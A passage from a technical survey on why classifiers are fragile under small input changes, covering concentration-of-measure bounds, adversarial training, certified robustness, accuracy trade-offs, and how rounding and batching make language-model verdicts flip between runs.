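| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.3 | 5% | 17.46% | 8.01% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 5% | 10.17% | 5.56% |

The CIFAR-10 region in the first row held 5.22% of the test images before widening. Concentration therefore forces at most about one more test image in a hundred to come within an attacker's reach.

Average brightness helps explain why the growth can be so small. If images filled the cube evenly, their average brightness would barely vary, so raising every pixel value by 0.03 would push practically all of them past the cut-off for the brightest 5%. But the pixels of a photograph tend to be bright or dark together, so photographs differ widely in average brightness and the same change moves few of them past the cut-off.

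### Where real errors fall

The search requires only that some error region exist, even an unlikely one such as the brightest photographs alone. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) object that this ignores the labels, so shuffling them would leave the estimate unchanged. They illustrate the problem with two normally distributed classes side by side. The slowest-growing region is the far end of one class, where any sensible classifier would be right, whereas real classifiers make most of their errors near the line between the classes.

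To make the estimate more realistic, they measured how much people disagree about each image. The data came from Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, who had 2,571 online workers sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into its ten classes. This gave 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. Zhang and Evans then scored each image as

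$$1 - p_{\text{assigned}} + p_{\text{rival}},$$

where $p_{\text{assigned}}$ is the share of people who chose the dataset's own label and $p_{\text{rival}}$ is the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 80% of people call a picture a cat, as the dataset does, and 16% call it a dog, the score is 0.36. A score of 0 means that everyone agrees with the dataset, 1 means that another label is equally popular, and 2 means that everyone prefers the same other label.

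More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1, and about 2% scored above 0.7. The average score was below 0.1 for all the images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for those that leading attack-resistant networks misjudged. These networks therefore make a disproportionate share of their errors on images that people also find unclear.

Zhang and Evans repeated the search for the slowest-growing region, but required an average score of at least 0.17. For a classifier with an 8% error rate and a cap of 8/255, the highest possible robust accuracy fell from about 90% to about 82%. The best network they compared had a robust accuracy of 66%. Ordinary errors account for 8 of the 34 points it lost, concentration for about 2, and the location of the errors for about 8. The remaining 16 or so are unexplained.

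The 82% limit depends on a threshold of 0.17 that Zhang and Evans took from existing networks, so it doesn't apply to a better classifier whose errors fall elsewhere. They also searched with boxes rather than half-spaces, and the true limit could be higher than the one they found. But adding the label requirement lowered the estimate even when they used boxes both with and without it, so the choice of shape can't explain the whole drop.

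Zhang and Evans also tested letting a classifier decline the images that people find most unclear. One attack-resistant network had a robust accuracy of 59.5%. When it skipped the 2% of images with uncertainty scores above 0.7, its robust accuracy on the rest rose to 60.4%. Skipping 2% could have raised it to 60.7% at most, so the network would have failed under attack on roughly six in seven of the skipped images. The scores therefore mostly picked out the right images, but too few to improve overall accuracy much. They also relied on about 50 human opinions per image, which nobody would have for a new image. When Zhang and Evans tried to find doubtful labels from a model's own predictions instead, the labels they found didn't match the ones people doubted.

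### The gap between labelled classes

Another way to take labels into account is to measure how far apart the classes are. For each training image, Yang and colleagues found the closest image with a different label. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, nearly seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. In MNIST the gap was 0.737, compared with an attack size of 0.1. In a subset of ImageNet it was 0.180, compared with 0.005, after they removed a few duplicates and noisy images. Test images were at least this far from training images of other classes.

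Half of each gap is larger than the attack, so some classifier can label all of these images correctly and withstand every attack of that size. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji (2019) uses the same idea to calculate the minimum error any classifier must have under attack, pairing nearby members of different classes as Dohmatob's bound does. At the usual attack sizes, no pairs in the sampled images are close enough, so the minimum error for those images is zero. Photographs outside the sample may be closer together, but Yang and colleagues argue that such pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets.

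These gaps are between existing photographs, and an altered photograph can become unclear without coming close to another one. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their own network, which was then the most robust, with 74% accuracy on attacked images. From this small study, they estimate that people would score only about 90% on attacked images, because some altered pictures no longer fit their original label. A network that changes its answer on those pictures may be right, though the standard test counts the change as a failure. The realistic target for CIFAR-10 may therefore be about 90% rather than 100%.

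### The same pictures at higher resolution

CIFAR-10 and MNIST images are tiny, whereas the theorems are about what happens as the dimension grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took large images and shrank them to several sizes, which changed the dimension but kept the content. They used three collections:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
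- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

To measure localization, they drew a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most. From the box's volume $V$ in $n$ dimensions, they calculated

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln V}{n},$$

so that $e^{-\lambda}$ is the typical length of a side. For the seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 for images 32 pixels wide to 2.91 for images 96 pixels wide. The typical side therefore shrank from 0.45 to about 0.05. The average rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for the food and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the generated images.

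With classes this small, Shafahi and colleagues' bound for the cube becomes negative. Even for the smallest seed images, it is uninformative until an attacker changes a typical value by about 0.5, half of its range. The changes that fooled the networks usually altered a typical value by 0.001 to 0.01.

The theorem was therefore silent on whether these networks had to be fragile, and attacks showed that they were. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, one for each combination of three datasets, four architectures, four image sizes and four kinds of training or defence. The four kinds were ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input and removal of noise from the input. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. These are the results for the most robust network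 of each size:

| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 pixels wide | Mean squared change, 400 pixels wide | Euclidean length, 64 pixels wide | Euclidean length, 400 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000315 | 0.0000566 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.0000033 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for the food, 15 for the seeds and more than 20 for the generated images. For the food and the generated images, it was lower at the largest size than at the smallest for every combination of architecture and defence.

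The total length of the change grew in all three datasets because the larger images have 39 times as many values, so whether larger images are "easier to fool" depends on the measure. Mean squared change is fairer for comparing what a viewer might notice, since an image's own length also grows with its size. If the larger images had been just enlargements of the smaller ones, the best achievable robustness, measured as a length, would have grown by a factor of 6.25. The observed lengths grew by factors of only about 1.3 to 2.6.

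But this extra fragility at higher resolution could be avoided. Someone with images 256 pixels wide could average each block of four by four pixels and give the result to a network for images 64 pixels wide. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so fooling this combination takes at least as large a mean squared change as fooling the smaller network alone. For the seeds, fooling the smaller network took nine times the mean squared change that fooled the best network trained on the larger images. The combination would lose fine detail, and the networks for smaller images were generally less accurate. So the larger networks may have gained accuracy from detail that is easy to tamper with. This would fit the result for the generated images, where telling the generators apart may depend on faint traces.

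Attackers could also choose which wrong answer the model gives. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that, for classes that fill the cube fairly evenly, forcing one particular verdict takes a change only a little longer than forcing any other verdict. The extra distance depends on how much of the cube has the chosen verdict, but not on the dimension. Like the bound, this theorem doesn't apply to real images because their classes are too localized. In the experiments on images 400 pixels wide, forcing a chosen verdict took changes about 1.5 to 2 times as long, on average, as forcing any other verdict. This ratio was lower than at 64 pixels for the seeds and the food, but slightly higher for the generated images.

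### How far to trust the boxes

The evidence for localization is weaker than the evidence for fragility. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions. An image 96 pixels wide has 27,648 dimensions, but the seed collection has only 300 photographs per class. So Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of each class. They could still measure boxes only for images up to 96 pixels wide, while the attacks used images up to 400 pixels wide.

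Some of the rise in $\lambda$ may also come from having too few images. About 30,000 images are plenty for measuring spread in 3,072 directions but barely enough for 27,648, which makes the estimated box too thin. With independent, normally distributed data, this would account for about 0.36 of the rise of 2.11 for the seeds. The altered copies of one photograph are far from independent, so the true effect could be larger. Even so, the lowest $\lambda$ for any class, 0.66, makes the bound useless at the sizes of change that fooled the networks.

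Small boxes also don't guarantee that a classifier can be robust, because the boxes of different classes could overlap heavily. The box around all the seed images together had a $\lambda$ of 0.43 to 2.31, so much of the localization is common to pictures of seeds in general rather than specific to one kind of seed. Heavy overlap is especially plausible for the generated images, because all ten generators worked from the same 100 prompts. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues didn't measure the separation between classes, which they consider intractable for the full distributions. They could have measured the gaps between sampled images, as Yang and colleagues did for other datasets. Without that measurement, we can't tell how robust a classifier for these images could be.

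### What concentration leaves unexplained

Concentration of measure alone therefore doesn't explain why image networks are so easy to fool. High dimension could still contribute through the enormous number of images that a network has to classify but wasn't trained on.

Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated how many directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Nearly all of the generated "cats" still looked like noise to people. Salvatore and colleagues argue that if the images a network classifies as cats spread across so many directions, some must lie close to every other image, including photographs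 of dogs and trucks. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had fewer such directions, down to about 250 for the most robust. In the most robust networks, some images generated for the classes with the fewest directions were recognizable as horses, dogs and deer.

This correlation may arise partly because a network's fragility raises its count, rather than the reverse. Random noise varies in all 3,072 directions, so if a tiny change is enough to make a network call noise a cat, the altered images will still vary in nearly all of them. But all 18 networks classify the same kinds of photographs, so the distribution of photographs can't explain why one network's count is 3,060 and another's is 250.

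## Instability that training adds or removes

Two networks with the same design, WideResNet-28-10, show how much training affects resistance to attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant image classifiers, lists one with ordinary training. It classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The other network was trained on deliberately altered images, including 20 million generated ones. It classifies 92.44% correctly without an attack and 67.31% under attack.

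### Training on the worst change

The second network owes its stability to adversarial training, which puts a search inside each step of learning. For a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert r \rVert_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + r),\, y_i\big),$$

where the loss $L$ measures how badly the network does on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. The inner search looks for the change $r$ that raises the loss most. It usually takes ten steps, each of which moves every pixel value by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has moved more than 8/255 in total. The outer update then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, which keeps its original label. Bartoldson and colleagues put the cost of each training step at nine times that of an ordinary one.

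Searching for an attack in one large step instead of ten small ones takes less compute but is risky. The network can learn a score that bends close to each training image, so that a single straight step misses errors that a longer search would find. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with the simplest one-step search and a cap of 12/255 still classified 80.23% of unaltered images correctly, but none under attack, so accuracy on ordinary images does not reveal the problem. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that one of the strongest fast methods collapses like this in about half of its training runs. A safeguard against drifting weights prevented the collapse in all four runs that used it.

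### More examples than accuracy needs

A network may also be unstable because it was trained on too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that learning a stable rule can take far more examples than learning an accurate one.

To see why, suppose each input is a list of $d = 3{,}072$ numbers. Class A has a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, class B has the opposite pattern, and every number also carries random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner takes a single labelled example as its estimate of the pattern and classifies new inputs by whether they match it. It is right about 98% of the time, because errors in the estimate mostly cancel over 3,072 numbers. But an attacker who can change each number by 0.5 can make these errors add up, and accuracy falls to about 1%. If the learner averages 20 examples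 instead, the estimate is much less noisy, and accuracy under the same attack is above 99%.

A better learning algorithm couldn't avoid the extra requirement. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, summarize the result as a gap between the two requirements that grows with $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 here. The quadratic network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on two spheres had a similar problem. After training on a million points it looked perfect, but most of its coefficients were wrong.

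Generated images can supply some of the missing examples. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same network on different mixtures of real and generated images (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). With only the real CIFAR-10 images, it classified 77.16% of test images correctly without an attack and 56.85% under a 40-step attack. When nine in ten training images were generated, these figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. The image generator had learned from CIFAR-10's photographs, so the gain required no new ones. Those photographs apparently contained information about stable classification that the network couldn't learn from them directly.

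### Enough parameters to be smooth

The size of a network can also limit its stability. The Lipschitz constant of a score is the fastest rate at which the score can change. With a constant of 10, the score can go from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.2, while with a constant of 1 it needs a distance of at least 2.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model $f$ with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions. Some labels are noisy, meaning that the input doesn't fully determine them. Let $\sigma_y^2$ be the average squared error that this noise would cause even for the best possible rule. If the model's error on its training data is lower than that by at least $\Delta$, it must have memorized some of the noise. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least

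$$c\,\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_y}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

for some constant $c$ and up to logarithmic factors. Fitting $n$ points takes only about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. If we set the other factors to 1 and scale the images to a length of about 1, a model with 1.5 million parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of about 10 or more, while a model with 154 million parameters could have a constant of 1.

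The proof uses concentration of measure again, this time for scores.

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, which here means that the output of any such function is almost always close to its average. The function therefore can't be near 1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. At least one of the two has a probability of roughly $e^{-d/L^2}$ or less.
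2. Suppose the labels are coin tosses between 1 and −1. About half of the $n$ examples then have the label that this function rarely outputs, so the chance that it fits them all is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. A model with $p$ parameters can represent only about $e^p$ noticeably different functions. For one of them to have a good chance of fitting, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

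Isoperimetry holds for points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. Photographs show much weaker concentration, so Bubeck and Sellke speculatively suggest replacing $d$ with a smaller "effective" dimension. Under that change, a robust model would need 1 to 10 million parameters for MNIST, where experiments had found good robust accuracy with 200,000 to 3 million. For ImageNet it would need 10 to 100 billion, about a hundred times as many as the robust networks of the time had.

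The law also depends on noise in the labels. Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres have no random labels, so a single threshold on the distance from the centre separates them smoothly, however many training points there are. The law also doesn't apply if a learner stops before it starts to memorize noise. This fits an observation that Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) recount in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*: late in adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images often falls while the training loss keeps improving.

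Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee stability, either. Bubeck and Sellke show that a model with $n(d+1)$ parameters can place a gentle bump in its score at every training point. This model fits its data smoothly, but its score is zero for any input far from all of those points.

Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped the isoperimetry assumption and proved a weaker bound, proportional to $\sqrt{n/p}$, for any data in a ball of radius 1. This leaves open that about $n$ parameters might be enough. They also proved a bound proportional to $n^{1/d}$ that holds however large the model is, because as points accumulate in a fixed space, neighbours with conflicting labels get closer together and a function that fits them both has to get steeper. For 50,000 points, $n^{1/d}$ is 224 in two dimensions but only 1.004 in 3,072, so this second bound is a problem for very large datasets with few dimensions.

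These bounds concern fitting the training data, but a claimant or a photographer cares about new cases. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two. Suppose the noise level is 0.05, a model's training error is 0.01, and the allowed change can move its score by at most 0.05. Its average error on altered training data is then at most $(0.1 + 0.05)^2 = 0.0225$, but no model can have an average error below 0.05 on new data. A smooth model that has memorized noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it will in use. The paper also mentions recent work extending the law from squared error to the losses classifiers commonly use.

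Network size is probably no longer the main obstacle to resisting attacks on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters that withstood attacks on 71.59% of images, compared with 70.69% for an earlier network with 267 million parameters and the same training budget. The smaller network did better because it was trained on more data.

### How far training has got

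Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network set the record for robust accuracy in 2024, at 73.71%. They trained it on 300 million generated images. They also fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling, which is about their estimate of human performance. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

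To estimate human performance, three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at all 2,629 images that the network had misclassified under attack. The researchers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labeled object. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like a different object, and most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer as the network. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. This estimate depends on the judgments of a few people who knew the project, but even if it is right, the network failed on 1,902 images that still showed the labeled object.

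The highest robust accuracy published in 2025 or 2026 appears to be 74.97%, from Wu, Song and colleagues' largest network. That network got 95.76% of unaltered images right.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
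| Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026, a smaller network | 95.13% | 72.03% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 30 points between 2018 and 2024, but by little more than one point afterwards. It is lower on harder tasks. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 44.07% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten.

All these figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that can miss harmful changes. A method called MeanSparse appeared to raise the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network to 75.28%, but RobustBench reports that an attack adapted to the method brought this down to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives 75.28% as the top score because Bunzel used only the standard attack.

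### Certifying a verdict by vote

Other methods replace the attack with a proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which a program can prove that no change within the limit alters the verdict. Certified accuracy can't exceed the accuracy measured by attacks, and the true robust accuracy lies between the two. For one network on RobustBench, the two figures are close, at 32.24% and 32.64%, but the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

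Randomized smoothing can certify much larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It makes many copies of an input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value, and returns the answer that the classifier gives most often. If the top answer has probability $p_1$ and the runner-up $p_2$, no change shorter than

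$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

can alter the result of the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$.

The formula follows from half-spaces being the worst case for normal noise. If an attacker moves the input by a distance $\delta$, the top answer's probability can fall no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \delta/\sigma)$, and it falls that far only if the boundary is flat and the attacker moves straight at it. The runner-up's probability can rise no higher than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_2) + \delta/\sigma)$. Setting these two bounds equal and solving for $\delta$ gives $R$.

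Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then $R = 0.125 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32$, so no change of Euclidean length below 0.32 can turn the verdict into "dog". If the vote is 51% to 49%, the certified radius is only 0.006, so the method also shows which verdicts have little protection. In practice, the tester estimates the probabilities from a sample and has to allow for sampling error.

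High dimension limits what such a certificate can cover. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of length 1.74. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, a tester can be 99.9% confident only that $p_1$ is at least 0.99993, which certifies a radius of $3.8\sigma$. Covering a length of 1.74 would therefore take noise with $\sigma = 0.46$, almost half the range from black to white. For a 224 by 224 photograph with changes capped at 4/255, the length is 6.1 and $\sigma$ would have to be 1.6. Averaging neighbouring pixels could recover the picture's outline but would lose the fine detail.

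Running a classifier 100,000 times per case is also expensive, and a certified verdict can still be wrong.

### When a model is too stable

A robustness certificate can guarantee a mistake, because if the true answer changes within the certified radius, the model must be wrong on one side of the change. Tramèr and co-authors demonstrated this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They altered handwritten digits until people read them as different digits, while keeping each change within the size that robust models were supposed to withstand. The models kept their old answers, even those with a mathematical proof of robustness. Training against ordinary adversarial examples, which change the model's answer but not the true one, made this opposite failure worse.

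Adversarial training can directly cause wrong verdicts near a boundary, because an altered image keeps its original label even if that label no longer fits. Suppose the legal income limit for a housing grant is £300, and a housing office trains a model to give the same verdict whenever a claimant's income changes by up to £5. An income of £298 should lead to a grant and one of £302 to a refusal, but the training would require each verdict to hold for the other income too. The model can't meet both requirements, and whichever it favours, some claimants get the wrong verdict. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs of the same problem in images, because the attacks used in training produced some pictures that no longer matched their labels.

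A model can become too stable without any such conflict in its training. Tramèr and his co-authors showed that ordinary datasets can contain features that predict the label and are harder to change than the correct label. If every eligible claimant in the office's records happened to have a council landlord, a model that used only the landlord would be accurate on those records. But it would ignore small changes in income, and it would keep granting the benefit to a council tenant whose income had risen past the limit.

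The right amount of stability depends on the case. A model should tolerate large changes to irrelevant features, small changes to relevant ones, and hardly any change to an income close to a cutoff. A single cap on how much each pixel value can change can't capture these differences.

### Does stability cost accuracy?

Many researchers believe that robust models must give up some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 186 attack-resistant models with ordinary ones. Where he could compare models with exactly the same architecture, the resistant ones were on average 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and type of attack. Only two resistant models were more accurate than the ordinary models he matched them with, each by less than half a point.

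This shows that making models robust has usually reduced their accuracy, but not that it has to. The models in his comparison date from 2018 to 2024, and the newer ones lost less accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues' network is more accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than the ordinary network on RobustBench, but it is also larger and was trained for far longer, and the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. Huang and colleagues raised both accuracy and robust accuracy by training networks to imitate the internal features of an image generator. On ImageNet, one network's accuracy rose from 74.40% to 76.30%, and its robust accuracy rose from 54.34% to 56.42%.

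Attempts to trade accuracy against robustness don't always work. Wu, Song and colleagues varied a setting that controls how much weight training gives to stability. Raising it from 3 to 6 lowered accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists results for two earlier methods on the same small network. On CIFAR-100, the newer one did worse on both measures, although its CIFAR-10 results looked like a trade-off, with accuracy 0.8 points higher and robust accuracy 0.7 points lower.

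Whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust depends on the task. Yang and colleagues showed that the classes in standard image collections are far enough apart for some classifier to be both on the images in them. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a task where the two goals conflict. One feature is either 1 or −1 and matches the correct answer 95% of the time. Another 2,500 features each lean toward the correct answer by 0.05, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging these weak features gives the right answer 99.4% of the time, but an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.1 reverses their lean and reduces accuracy to 0.6%. Using the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack. The paper's theorem implies that any classifier that is right 99% of the time on this task is right at most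 19% of the time under attack.

In that example, the extra accuracy comes entirely from evidence that is easy to change. Writing style could be the same kind of evidence in lending. If careful prose slightly predicts repayment, a model that ignores it will be a little less accurate on past applications. But applicants can easily change their style, and once they learn that it matters, it may stop predicting repayment.

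## How often language models' verdicts flip, and why

The theorems about images don't transfer directly to language models, because the theorems assume that inputs fill a space with a meaningful distance. Texts are separate points, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between them.

Inside the model, however, text becomes a set of continuous numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, replaces each word or piece of a word with a list of 4,096 numbers. A decision boundary runs through that space too, perhaps very close to the numbers for some word. But the model's vocabulary has only about 128,000 words and pieces, so typed text can reach only that many points at each position, and there may be no word in the direction of the nearest part of the boundary. Researchers therefore can't work out how often real verdicts flip from a theorem about the whole space,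 and have to measure it.

How often a verdict flips depends on where the change enters. A model writes its answer one word at a time. At each step it scores every word in its vocabulary, adds one of the high-scoring words to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The model makes only one such choice if the prompt asks for a bare yes or no, but hundreds if the prompt asks for reasons first, and each of those can affect all the later ones.

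### Rounding and near-ties

Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can matter. In BF16, a compact number format that many language models use, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. A server usually processes many people's requests in one batch, and the order of additions can depend on the batch's size, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.

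Such differences matter only if the two best words nearly tie. Let $g$ be the gap between their scores in one run, and let $\delta$ be the amount by which rounding changes that gap in another run. The model picks a different word when

$$g + \delta < 0.$$

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a text that begins "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". One run continues with "eggs" and another with "butter", and from there the two recipes may have little in common.

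In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The preferred next word changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the gap was below 0.05. Running the texts one at a time again changed nothing.

The number format makes a large difference. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) calculates that rounding errors are about eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, another 16-bit format, because BF16 keeps three fewer binary digits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the same ratio. In BF16 the preferred word changed at about 1% of steps, and in the 32-bit format FP32 it never changed. The effect of batching also depended on the length of the text. At one length batching never changed the gap, so testing only that length would have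 made the model look perfectly repeatable, but at a somewhat shorter length batching changed the gap at more than half of the steps for most batch sizes.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the two most likely words at 2.6 million steps in three models. At a typical step the top word was far ahead. At about 1% of steps the two were nearly tied, with a gap below 0.1, so the top word was at most about 10% more likely than the runner-up. The gap was below 0.001 at about one step in 10,000.

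They also ran each model in BF16 on three types of processor, and found that moving from one type to another typically shifted the gap by 0.063. Near zero, the share of steps with a gap below $x$ is roughly proportional to $x$, at around $0.1x$. About 0.63% of gaps are therefore small enough for a shift of 0.063 to matter, and half of those shifts go in the harmless direction, which leaves a chance $p$ of about 0.3% that any one word changes. Over $L$ words, the chance of at least one change is

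$$1 - (1-p)^L.$$

The chance that an answer will differ is 0.3% for one word and about 61% for 300 words, and a difference is almost certain for 3,000 words. Measurements roughly match this pattern, with written answers differing between processors on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the task.

Higher numerical precision makes verdict flips caused by rounding error rarer but never rules them out, because cutting the error to a tenth still leaves about a tenth of the flips.

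A changed word needn't change the verdict, since two lines of reasoning can reach the same answer. In one case that Cooper and colleagues traced, a tie changed a word in the solution to a maths problem but not the result. Rounding does sometimes change the final answer, though. Cooper and colleagues cite a finding from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that accuracy on a set of competition problems varied by up to 9% between combinations of hardware and batch size, which could happen only if some final answers changed.

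When two answers are nearly tied, the boundary between them can be highly fragmented. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) took the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted the numbers that represent it inside the model until the two best next words were almost level. They then moved those numbers in steps of $10^{-10}$ over a small grid. The winning word differed between about 16% of neighbouring points, and the grid broke up into roughly 800 separate patches, where a smooth boundary would have divided it into two. The cause is rounding, which cancels most tiny changes and turns a few into sudden jumps. No claimant could make changes this small by typing, and the near-tie was artificial. But the result suggests that when scores are this close, a tiny change could flip the verdict whichever answer is ahead.

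Engineers can remove nearly all of this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* proposed storing a model in BF16 but calculating in FP32. Cooper and colleagues tested this and found that it cut the share of answers that differed between processors to about 0.5% or less. With their own method, which also fixes the order of most additions, answers differed on only one problem across twelve combinations of model and task.

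Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained the model to widen the gap between its two most likely words wherever that gap was small. The share of texts that came out differently in a batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The training widens the lead of whichever word is already ahead, whether or not that word is right, so applying it to verdicts could make a close case look clear.

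### The same question twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured how often a model's verdict, and not just its wording, changes when the same legal question is repeated. They took 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. They had a model summarize each case in five paragraphs, with the names changed and the best arguments for both sides included. They then asked three other models which party should win, repeating the identical prompt 20 times per case at temperature zero.

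Over 20 runs of each question, GPT-4o gave both answers on 43.0% of the questions, Gemini 1.5 on 50.4% and Claude 3.5 on 10.6%. These figures are higher than the chance that a second run reverses the first, because one different answer in 20 runs is enough for a question to count as unstable. If every run had a 5% chance of departing from the model's usual answer, 64% of questions would show at least one departure. On many of their unstable questions, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 departed from their usual answer in only one or two runs.

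A legal expert who compared opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently. For example, one question depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was broader than necessary, and the models sometimes found that it was and sometimes that it wasn't.

The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance. A question's difficulty therefore explains only a small part of the instability, and the rest depends on the model.

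Nobody seems to have repeated this test on newer models. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave some of the same cases to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but to measure persuasion they varied the advocates' arguments instead of repeating one prompt.

Repeatability also depends on what the model has to produce. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in the same set of court judgments twice, finding 78 issues in one run and 83 in the other. Only 63 appeared in both. Grading against fixed instructions was much more consistent. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), a model graded 50 transcripts of oral programming exams five times each, and for 44 of them all five scores were within 5 points of one another. A 5-point difference could still change the result for a student one point above the pass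 mark, but not for one 20 points above it.

Sometimes a prompt that appears to be repeated has actually changed. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for one Llama model inserts today's date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date changed the output on up to 37.6% of problems. A claimant who resubmits an identical form the next day may therefore be giving the model a different input.

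### Why a lower temperature doesn't remove the effect of wording

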